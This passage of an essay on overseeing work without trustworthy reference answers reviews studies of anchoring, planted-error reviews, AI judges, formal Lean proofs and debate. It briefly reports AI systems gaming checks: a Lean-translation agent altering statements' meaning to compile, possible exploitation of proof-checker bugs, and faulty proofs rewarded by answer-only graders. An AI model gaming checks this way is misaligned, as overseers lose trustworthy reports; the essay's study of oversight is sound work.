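At the third step, the marker opens the reference solution, which gives one mark for proving the case *n* = 1. The student has no such step, and a marker who had started from the solution might have deducted a mark for this and missed the real gap. With the first record, the marker can see that a pairing argument doesn't need a starting case. The reference can also correct the marker. If the marker had overlooked odd values of *n*, the reference's induction, which covers every *n*, might prompt a second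 look. Any change then needs a reason based on the student's argument, not just on its difference from the solution. The marker should see another marker's grade, or an AI's, last, because it is the most likely to replace the marker's own judgement.

Marking differs from forensic work because the same reference solution applies to every script, whereas each fingerprint case brings a new comparison print. Once markers have used the solution on the first script, they can't judge the rest without knowing it. They could read all the scripts before seeing the solution and return to them afterwards, but that might nearly double the work. It would take less work for a few markers to judge a sample of scripts before anyone sees the solution, and to add the valid alternatives they find to the marking scheme.

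### Whether the order makes a difference

Critics argued that the proposal went further than its evidence supported. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied to the 2008 letter that nobody knew how common the bias was in DNA analysis, so nobody would know whether the procedure had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner, reviewed the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited and found that several had tested students instead of qualified examiners. One study of 48 forensic science students had found no effect from a known print or background information.

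Krane and colleagues answered that people in every field tend to see what they expect, and that the procedure costs almost nothing. They cited an experiment in which four of six handwriting examiners who had suggestive information about a case wrongly attributed forged signatures to a suspect. None of the six examiners without this information did. However, the first group had handwriting from one suspect and the second from three, so the information may not explain the whole difference.

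They also cited fingerprint experts who re-examined pairs they had already judged, this time with misleading background information. The experts abandoned 5 of 24 earlier identifications and 1 of 24 earlier exclusions. These experiments show that irrelevant information can influence experts, but not that seeing the reference second leads to better decisions than seeing it first.

The large fingerprint study can't settle this either, because all 170 examiners saw the crime-scene mark first. The one false identification happened even though the software enforced the recommended order. The order did leave a record of the examiner's first impression, which made it easy to spot that the examiner had revised it wholesale.

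In some tasks, order seems to matter very little. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* asked participants to decide how people with a single gunshot wound had died, for example by suicide or homicide. Participants relied on the background story more than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first, and changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the story. The researchers suggest that order matters most when the physical evidence is moderately informative. If that also applies to marking, order should matter most for partly correct work and least for a bare guess or a flawless proof.

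None of this forensic evidence involves exam markers or AI judges, so it can't show how much the procedure would help them. An AI judge would be easier to test than a person, because a developer can start each script in a fresh session without the solution. The judge would give a verdict with reasons, then receive the reference and give a second verdict. The main danger is that the first verdict anchors the second, just as a judge's own wrong answer can mislead it when used as the reference. Strict limits on revision would therefore suit overseers who can solve the problem, but others would need more freedom to change a mistaken first verdict.

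## Whether reviewers miss errors that the reference answer does not cover

The marker in the odd-numbers example might have missed the gap in the student's proof by starting from the solution, but an invented example can't show that this happens in practice.

A reviewer with a reference could miss an error for three reasons. The error may not conflict with anything in the reference, so even a perfect comparison would not reveal it. The reference, or a list of known faults, may draw the reviewer's attention to some parts of the work and away from others. Or the reviewer may see that the answer matches and stop looking. Showing the reference later might help with the last two problems, but finding an error that doesn't conflict with the reference requires checking the work another way.

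### Right answers with faulty arguments

Suppose a student has to find the smallest value of *x* + 1/*x* for positive *x*. The answer is 2, at *x* = 1. The student notes that swapping *x* and 1/*x* leaves the sum unchanged, and concludes that the smallest value must occur where the two are equal. The answer is right but the argument is invalid. The same reasoning would prove that 2 is also the largest value, which is false because *x* = 10 gives 10.1.

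An overseer who has only the final answer, 2, has no way to detect this. An overseer with a worked solution has a better chance. The solution would show that *x* + 1/*x* − 2 equals (*x* − 1)²/*x*, which is never negative for positive *x*, and the overseer could notice that the student's answer has no equivalent step.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI models reach right answers through faulty arguments. The corpus contains 5,062 model-written proofs of 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. Thirteen judges, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection rounds, marked each proof correct or incorrect. For 112 problems with a final answer, the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, and the judges then checked the reasoning.

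Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a valid proof. A program that compares only final answers would rate Gemini and o3 about equal. It would accept every faulty proof that reached the correct answer, and would reward those proofs if it were used to supply rewards in training.

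A proof could fail for leaving out too much as well as for a false step, so the gap doesn't measure wrong reasoning alone. The models also date from 2025, and the gap varied so much between models with similar final-answer accuracy that a newer model's accuracy would be a poor guide to its gap. Faulty proofs usually come without a warning. The models said they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114.

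Dekoninck and colleagues conclude from this study that access to a worked solution does little to improve AI judges' error detection, even though it ought to expose more of these errors than a final answer does. Eight judges assessed 292 proofs with and without the official solution. The change in accuracy averaged about one point, and ranged from a loss of 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a gain of 4.7 for a small model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored 89.3% without the solution and 89.0% with it.

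The result is also mild evidence against the idea that a solution distracts judges from errors it doesn't cover, because a strong distraction should have lowered their accuracy. But overall accuracy would also stay the same if the judges caught more of the covered errors and missed equally many more of the uncovered ones.

The human judges had official solutions whenever these were available, and they still overlooked errors. Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had missed a mistake. If each judge errs independently at a rate *p*, then

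0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives a *p* of about 5%, or more if judges tend to miss the same mistakes. No group of judges worked without solutions for comparison, so these misses can't be blamed on the solutions.

### A comment about one kind of bug

Code review allows a cleaner test of attention, because researchers can plant several bugs, mention one to reviewers and see whether they find the others. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, 2020) did this online with 85 developers, 73% of whom had at least three years' professional experience.

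Each developer reviewed one of two short Java changes. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other similar bug and to distract them from the third.

In the first change, the comment was about a missing ("null") value passed into a function, which can crash the program. In the second, it was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the code returns the wrong result. An odds ratio of 1 in the table means the comment made no difference.

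| Change | Bug still to find | Found with the comment | Found without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Same kind: null value | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.2 (2.2 to 67.9) |
| First | Different kind: wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09 to 2.0) |
| Second | Same kind: corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.8 (0.5 to 5.8) |
| Second | Different kind: null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25 to 2.6) |

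The comment clearly helped reviewers with null values passed into a function. Developers seldom check for these because they expect the calling code to have done so, and the comment reminded them. It made no clear difference to whether reviewers found the corner-case bug, a kind they look for anyway.

Developers who saw a comment were slightly less likely to find the unmentioned bug in both code changes, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across both changes, 63% of them found it, compared with 71% of developers who saw no comment. Because the sample was so small, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 28 percentage points to a rise of about 11.

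Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and do not distract. They argue that even a much larger study with the same ratios would find only a trivial effect. That seems too confident, because a drop of 16 points, as seen in the first change, would matter to anyone relying on the review if it were real. The experiment found no convincing evidence of distraction, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

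The null result doesn't seem to have occurred because the developers were unusually resistant to priming. In a separate test, the researchers flashed words containing the letter T and then asked them how common the letter is in English. About 70% of the developers overestimated it, as people in earlier experiments had.

A comment about a bug may also affect reviewers differently from a reference answer. A reviewer who reads the comment learns that the code has at least one fault, which is a reason to look for more, whereas a reference that agrees with the work suggests that there are no faults to find.

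### A partial list of faults

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested longer lists. They planted 48 faults in 12 small programs, ranging from duplicated code to a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Twenty-nine developers with professional experience wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they started without an existing review. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, which mentioned 42% of the planted faults on average along with many other complaints. In the third, they started from a complete list of the planted faults, which the researchers had written but presented as the work of an AI.

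Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's list reported a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as reviewers who started without one. Those given the list found hardly any planted faults that it didn't mention, and Tufano and colleagues infer that the list biased them.

This appears to be a large effect. If reviewers had kept everything on the list and found half of the remaining 58%, they would have caught 71% of the faults. They added about 8 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the faults that ChatGPT had missed.

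The inference assumes that the missed faults were as easy to find as the listed ones, but they may well have been harder. If unaided reviewers found nearly all the faults that ChatGPT finds and few of the others, they would also end up at about 50%, and the list would not have caused reviewers to miss any faults. Settling this would require comparing how often reviewers with and without the list found the unlisted faults.

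The complete list allows a rough check of that kind, because reviewers could still report problems that nobody had planted. They kept all four listed faults on average and reported 9.6 issues in total, so they found about 5.6 others on their own. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues, of which about two would have been planted faults, leaving about 5.7 others. By this estimate, the list did not reduce the number of other issues reviewers found. The estimate mixes means with a median, and many of the other issues were minor.

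The locations of the reviewers' comments give some support for the attention effect. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in all three conditions, but the 24 unaided reviews together covered 484 different lines, compared with 407 for those that began with the complete list and 371 for those that began with ChatGPT's. Part of this difference is automatic, because reviewers who keep the same comments will comment on the same lines, and they kept 89% of ChatGPT's. But the reviews of one program, which the researchers show in detail, suggest that the kept comments don't explain the whole difference. Three unaided reviewers raised a total of eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three reviewers with ChatGPT's list raised only three.

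If this holds more widely, it would harm teams more than individuals, because each reviewer would find as much as before but a second reviewer who starts from the same list would add less. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has finished, the same remedy forensic scientists proposed for reference prints. They also warn that their study may have been too small. They estimate that ChatGPT's list had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted fault, but it could plausibly have halved or doubled them.

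The judges of the Open Proof Corpus also worked with AI-written lists: after the first several hundred proofs, the grading page showed them possible problems flagged by o4-mini, without its verdict. The judges said this made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the judges' verdicts agreed with o4-mini's before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This suggests that the lists didn't bias the verdicts towards o4-mini's, but it doesn't test whether judges overlooked mistakes that o4-mini had failed to flag.

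### Checklists

A checklist lists kinds of error to look for, whether or not the work contains them. *Horizons*, a Swiss research magazine, describes an experiment in which Wurzel Gonçalves asked 70 people to review simple and complex code with a step-by-step guided checklist, a plain checklist or no aid. Inexperienced reviewers found more errors in simple code with the guided checklist, but the plain one worked better for complex code. Wurzel Gonçalves thinks the guided checklist restricted reviewers who would have done better to find their own way through the code. Overall, though, the amount of guidance was not strongly related to how well people reviewed.

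That explanation fits the claim that guidance narrows attention, but the total number of errors found can't confirm it. A checklist could raise the total by helping reviewers find the errors it lists, even while making them worse at finding the rest.

In scientific peer review, reminding referees to use a checklist seems to change little. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers two trials in which journals emailed referees a reminder to check items on reporting checklists. Across 421 manuscripts, the share of items reported adequately rose by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Some referees may have ignored the email, so the trials don't show how a checklist affects those who follow it.

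### What referees miss without any reference

Journal referees have no reference answer, since a new study tries to find out something nobody knows. Their performance shows how many errors people miss without a reference that could distract them.

In a trial at a general medical journal, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Hiding the authors' names or requiring referees to sign their reports did not change how many they found.

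Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 referees from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each referee received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. On average, referees reported 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors. Individual referees varied a good deal, and *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the lowest average. Short training courses had only a slight effect. Cochrane estimates, with low certainty, that training helps referees find about half an extra error, based on one trial of 418 referees.

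These referees missed between two thirds and three quarters of the serious errors. An overseer who misses an error that the reference answer does not cover might therefore have missed it without the reference too. A study that counts such misses needs a comparison group that worked without the reference.

The figures probably overstate how many errors referees fail to notice. The researchers could count only the errors that referees wrote down, and a referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more.

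### When the conclusion is welcome

Referees often have a view about what a study should find, and this expectation can act as an unofficial reference answer. A referee who believes that a longer course of antibiotics prevents infections may assume that a paper reaching this conclusion is correct, and check its methods less closely.

An experiment by the surgeon Seth Leopold's team, described in Science News' *Journal bias*, comes close to testing this. The team invented a trial in which every surgical patient received antibiotics before the operation and half received them for another 24 hours afterwards. In one version of the paper, one treatment did better, while in the other there was no clear difference. The versions were otherwise identical, including the same five subtle errors. The team sent them at random to referees of two orthopaedic journals, who knew only that they might receive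 a test paper sometime that year.

The full results, published in 2010, cover reviews from 210 referees. Those who read the positive version found an average of 0.41 of the five errors, compared with 0.85 for those who read the version with no difference. Referees of the positive version also scored the methods section higher, at 8.24 against 7.53, although the text was identical in both versions. About 97% of them recommended publication, compared with about 80% of those who read the other version.

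This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that the number of errors a reviewer reports depends on more than the errors themselves, because the conclusion changed while the errors stayed the same. But the referees with the no-difference version still missed more than four of the five errors on average, so most of the misses had some other cause.

It's less clear that the conclusion worked as a reference answer. Leopold chose the question because surgeons were still debating it, so many of the referees may not have expected the positive result. They may have just liked it more. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an older experiment in which Scandinavian referees read the same paper in English or in their own language. They rated the English version as stronger and missed more of its planted errors. A paper's language can't serve as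 an answer key, so a good overall impression may be enough to make a referee check less carefully.

The experiment also had no neutral version. A positive result may have made referees less careful, or a null result may have made them more careful, perhaps because they looked for a reason the trial had found nothing.

Unlike a reference answer, a reviewer's expectation has not been shown to be correct, so a true but surprising finding will look like a mismatch. The expectation also covers only the main result, whereas a worked solution can help an overseer find a bad step. For example, a referee's belief that antibiotics work can't help them notice that a trial assigned its patients in a biased way.

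### Whether a match ends the search

There is little direct evidence that markers with many scripts to grade give full marks for a correct final answer without checking the rest of the work, though it seems likely.

Schroter and colleagues found that referees who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who did not. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection had noticed a paper's biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some referees may have formed a good opinion early and stopped looking for errors. But finding a serious error is also a reason to recommend rejection, which would produce the same pattern even if no referee stopped early.

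The code review experiments suggest the opposite. Spadini and colleagues checked whether developers who had found one bug were less likely to find a second, and saw no significant effect. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers with the complete list of planted faults took an average of 57 minutes, compared with 42 for unaided reviewers. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the list made reviewers finish early. They seem to have spent the extra time reading the list's comments and checking them against the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which automated review comments were also associated with longer closing times, although those times include the work of fixing the change.

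However, these reviewers had lists of faults to check rather than a reference answer that matched the work under review. The closest case is the set of 112 problems in the Open Proof Corpus, where every solution that reached the judges had the right final answer. The judges still failed a large share of o3's proofs, so a matching answer doesn't stop experts from reading on when they are told to check the whole argument. A teacher whose marking scheme gives most of the marks for the final answer has much less reason to read on.

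## What can stand in for a reference answer when none exists

Software testers had to check work without reference answers long before AI models wrote proofs. In their field, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. The simplest oracle is a list of expected outputs, but Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that many programs have no usable oracle. People write some programs because they don't know the answer, and other programs produce more output than anyone could check. Testers now call this the oracle problem.

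Testers can detect some failures without a reference answer, because a crash is wrong for almost any program. To detect others, they can compare the outputs of independently written programs or check known relations between outputs.

### Comparing independent programs

A tester can have someone else write a second program to the same specification and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. If they agree, both programs may be right, or they may share a fault.

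In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured how often faults coincide in independently written programs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence system, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions almost never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent faults would produce. Some parts of the task were harder than others, so programmers who had not worked together made mistakes in the same places.

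AI models that check each other have the same weakness, as the correlated errors of AI judges showed. The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking what is wrong with it. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi still reads the argument critically because the models' agreement doesn't settle whether it is correct.

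### Testing known relations between outputs

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) reviews a method that needs only one program. The tester finds a relation that correct outputs must satisfy, runs the program on two related inputs and checks whether the relation holds. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester who doesn't know the value of sin(12) can still run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and check whether the results match.

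A wrong program can still pass. In the seventh century, the Indian mathematician Bhaskara I gave this approximation for angles between 0 and π:

sin x ≈ 16x(π − x) / (5π² − 4x(π − x))

Replacing *x* with π − *x* leaves the formula unchanged, so a program that used it would pass the test at every angle in that range. Yet at *x* = 1 the formula gives 0.8402 instead of 0.8415. A second relation, sin²(*x*) + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1, exposes the error, because the formula gives a sum of 0.9976 at *x* = 1. A program that returned −sin(*x*) would pass both tests and be wrong almost everywhere. Another check, such as whether the sine of a small positive angle is positive, would catch that.

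Such relations exist for many programs. If every road runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. A search engine should not find more pages when the user adds a word to the query. Segura and colleagues found more than 12 areas of application in 119 papers, but identifying effective relations remains an open problem.

Such checks are one-sided, because they can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how weak a pass can be as evidence that an answer is correct. They applied partial checks to a small model's answers, then graded the verdicts against the known correct answers.

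| Task | Partial check | Wrong answers caught | Passed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and puzzle constraints | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | The model looks for errors in its own answers | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The public tests caught a similar share of wrong answers in both programming sets, but a pass meant much less on TACO, where the model solved far fewer problems. Suppose a share *p* of the work is right, and a check never fails right work and catches a share *r* of wrong work. Then

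share of passed work that is wrong = (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

If a check catches 90% of wrong work, 9% of the work it passes is wrong when half of all the work is right, and 66% is wrong when only 5% is right. A pass is therefore weaker evidence on harder tasks, even if the check catches the same share of errors.

Xu and colleagues responded by training models only on the rejections. Their smaller model originally solved 46.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. This rose to 52.9% after the training, compared with 48.9% under a common method that also rewards passes.

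### Formal proof checking and the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, formal proofs offer a much stronger check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel does the checking, so an overseer can rely on the result without following the proof.

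The biggest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code, made with the AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so ordinary refereeing was impossible.

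Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

| Question | How people checked the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library |
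| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. This takes two lines of code, plus the library's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so it is unlikely that anyone shaped the statement to suit the proof.

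The third question matters because a changed definition somewhere in the 17 million lines of code could make the statement trivial. To rule this out, community members wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. The comparison tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the individual checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Another stopped at its default step limit on five files, but passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, and Claude had also helped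 write the proof, so it's important that many other people reproduced the compilation.

Using several proof checkers is another way to compare independent programs, and it can also fail if they share a fault. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people saw a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and the other checkers. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen an AI try this without being asked. A flaw in Lean's logic would be worse, because every checker that implemented the logic correctly would share it.

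Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false statement. That proof is relative to set theory, so instead of trusting Lean's logic, users have to trust a system that most mathematicians already rely on. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof too.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Few theorems have a formal statement as short and well vetted as the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with n ≥ 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will compile the statement, but no valid proof of it exists, so anyone who tried to prove it would quickly discover the mistake.

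Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, which means there is a single point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every point *y*. A mistaken Lean version requires only that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this version, and a reader who trusted the theorem's name would think the proof had established much more.

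Checking the statement can itself be a large job. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. In the Xena post, he writes that the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is evidence against many mistakes, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a real one off the list and make the theorem false. But it would not rule out a definition so loose that the theorem became easy to prove.

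The Lean code accompanying a paper sometimes proves a different theorem from the one people care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result, but readers could wrongly assume it does.

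*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI translations into Lean go wrong. The study used 227 statements from university textbooks and an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could revise its code after seeing Lean's error messages. The agent's translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that real errors accounted for 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap. Lean's error messages explained most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements whose translations failed the faithfulness check. An AI that gets feedback only on whether its code compiles can get it to compile by changing the meaning of the statement.

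### A true theorem with an unchecked argument

Lean can accept a proof of a faithfully translated statement even when the accompanying written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The task is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their written proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the written proof into Lean, it found the correct factors and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

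The same thing can happen in research. OpenAI proved in 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest lemma in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. A mathematician who reuses the written lemma is relying on a claim that the Lean proof does not cover, though Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the lemma is false.

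They conclude that AI-written proofs still need ordinary peer review, even when Lean has confirmed the theorem. They also argue that faithful translation is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. We can't infer from the worst case how often ordinary translations fail.

### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

Some open problems need neither a formal proof nor an expert reader, because a short program can check any proposed answer. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 113 problems of this kind, most of them unsolved, in a benchmark called HorizonMath. It has three kinds of check:

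- For an object that nobody has found, a program tests whether the proposed object has every required property.
- For a record that may not be the best possible, such as how densely shapes can pack together, a program measures whether the proposal beats the published record.
- For a number that people can calculate but have no exact formula for, a program compares the proposed formula with the number to as many as 20 digits.

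GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results this way. The first two checks can confirm that an object has the required properties and that a new record beats the figure in the benchmark. They can't show that a record is the best possible or, when every attempt fails, that the object doesn't exist.

A formula can match a target number to many digits without being exactly equal to it. For example, e^(π√163) and the whole number 640320³ + 744 agree to well over 20 digits but differ by less than a trillionth, so a 20-digit comparison would wrongly accept them as equal. Wang and colleagues therefore treat matching formulas as high-confidence conjectures until someone proves them. They also show models no more than five significant figures of the target, which makes it harder to adjust a formula until it fits, and use an AI to screen for forbidden shortcuts. Unlike the numerical comparison,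 that screening depends on the AI's judgement.

A new algorithm may need a proof even when its outputs are easy to check. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that the main ideas came from an AI model and that the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them.

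An overseer can easily check a single tree by confirming that it connects every point without a loop, and that each link left out costs at least as much as every link on the tree's route between the same two points. But checking any number of trees could not show that the algorithm always finds a correct one, or that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Those claims cover infinitely many networks, so people had to check the reasoning. Simplifying it probably helped, since a shorter argument has fewer steps that could be wrong.

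### Consistency checks on models that outperform people

Testing known relations between answers also works on models whose individual answers nobody can grade. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied it to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They found that a superhuman chess engine gave different evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

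An overseer can catch some errors without knowing the right answer by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a law will pass and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so at least one is off by 10 percentage points or more, though the overseer can't tell which. A model can pass this check and still be useless, for example by answering 50% to every question of this kind.

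Consistency checks can find some faults in models that outperform every available expert, but passing them is weak evidence of accuracy. That evidence could become weaker if developers trained models on the checks, because a model might learn to make its mistakes consistently.

### Debate between models

Debate uses one model to find faults in another's answer. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who could not answer the question alone. Suppose one model defends a 40-step proof and the other believes it is wrong. The second model has to name a faulty step, and the first has to defend it. They continue until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check, so the judge never has to search the whole proof.

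The proposal shows that, in theory, debate greatly extends what a limited judge can decide. A judge working alone can confirm answers that come with a short, checkable certificate, as many HorizonMath answers do. With debate, the same judge could also settle questions that have no such certificate, provided the debaters play perfectly and honest arguments win.

Experiments on real models partly support using debate in place of a reference answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations, so part of the benefit came from source material. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable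 Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

Debate fails to catch an error when neither debater notices it, or when the judge finds the wrong side more persuasive. Two copies of one model are especially likely to miss the same error. But an objection can be valuable without a full debate. On the day of the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres notes that within about eight hours, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

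### Source material and observed outcomes

Overseers can use source material to catch an unfaithful answer even when nobody knows the right one. For example, they can compare a Lean statement with the theorem in a paper. This doesn't establish whether the source's claims are true, and the source may contain too little information to settle the question, as the solar-cell passages did.

An experiment or a later event can supply an answer that no overseer had when the AI gave its own. A laboratory can make a proposed material and measure it, and a forecast can be compared with what happened. This is often the only evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the AI's reasoning, but it tends to be late and noisy.

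Forecast scores, for example, can be noisy. A common score is (p − o)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If independent events each have a true probability of 70%, a model that always forecasts 70% will score better than one that always forecasts 60% by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single event has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 events.

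Outcomes are also available only for the options people tried. If a company follows an AI's plan and profits rise, nobody observes what profits would have been under another plan. A randomised experiment can compare plans for a decision that people make many times, but not for one they make once. For the riskiest decisions, an overseer who waited for the outcome would be too late to prevent harm.

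### Measuring an overseer with planted errors

Most of these substitutes still need an overseer to use judgement somewhere, so it helps to know how reliable that overseer is. One way to find out is to plant errors in the real work and count how many the overseer finds, as researchers have done with journal referees. If planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, the same count gives an estimate of the errors that remain:

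natural errors in total ≈ natural errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

Suppose an overseer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones. If the 75% detection rate also holds for natural errors, there are an estimated 40 of them, and 10 remain unfound. But if natural errors are half as likely to be found as planted ones, the estimate rises to 80, with 50 unfound.

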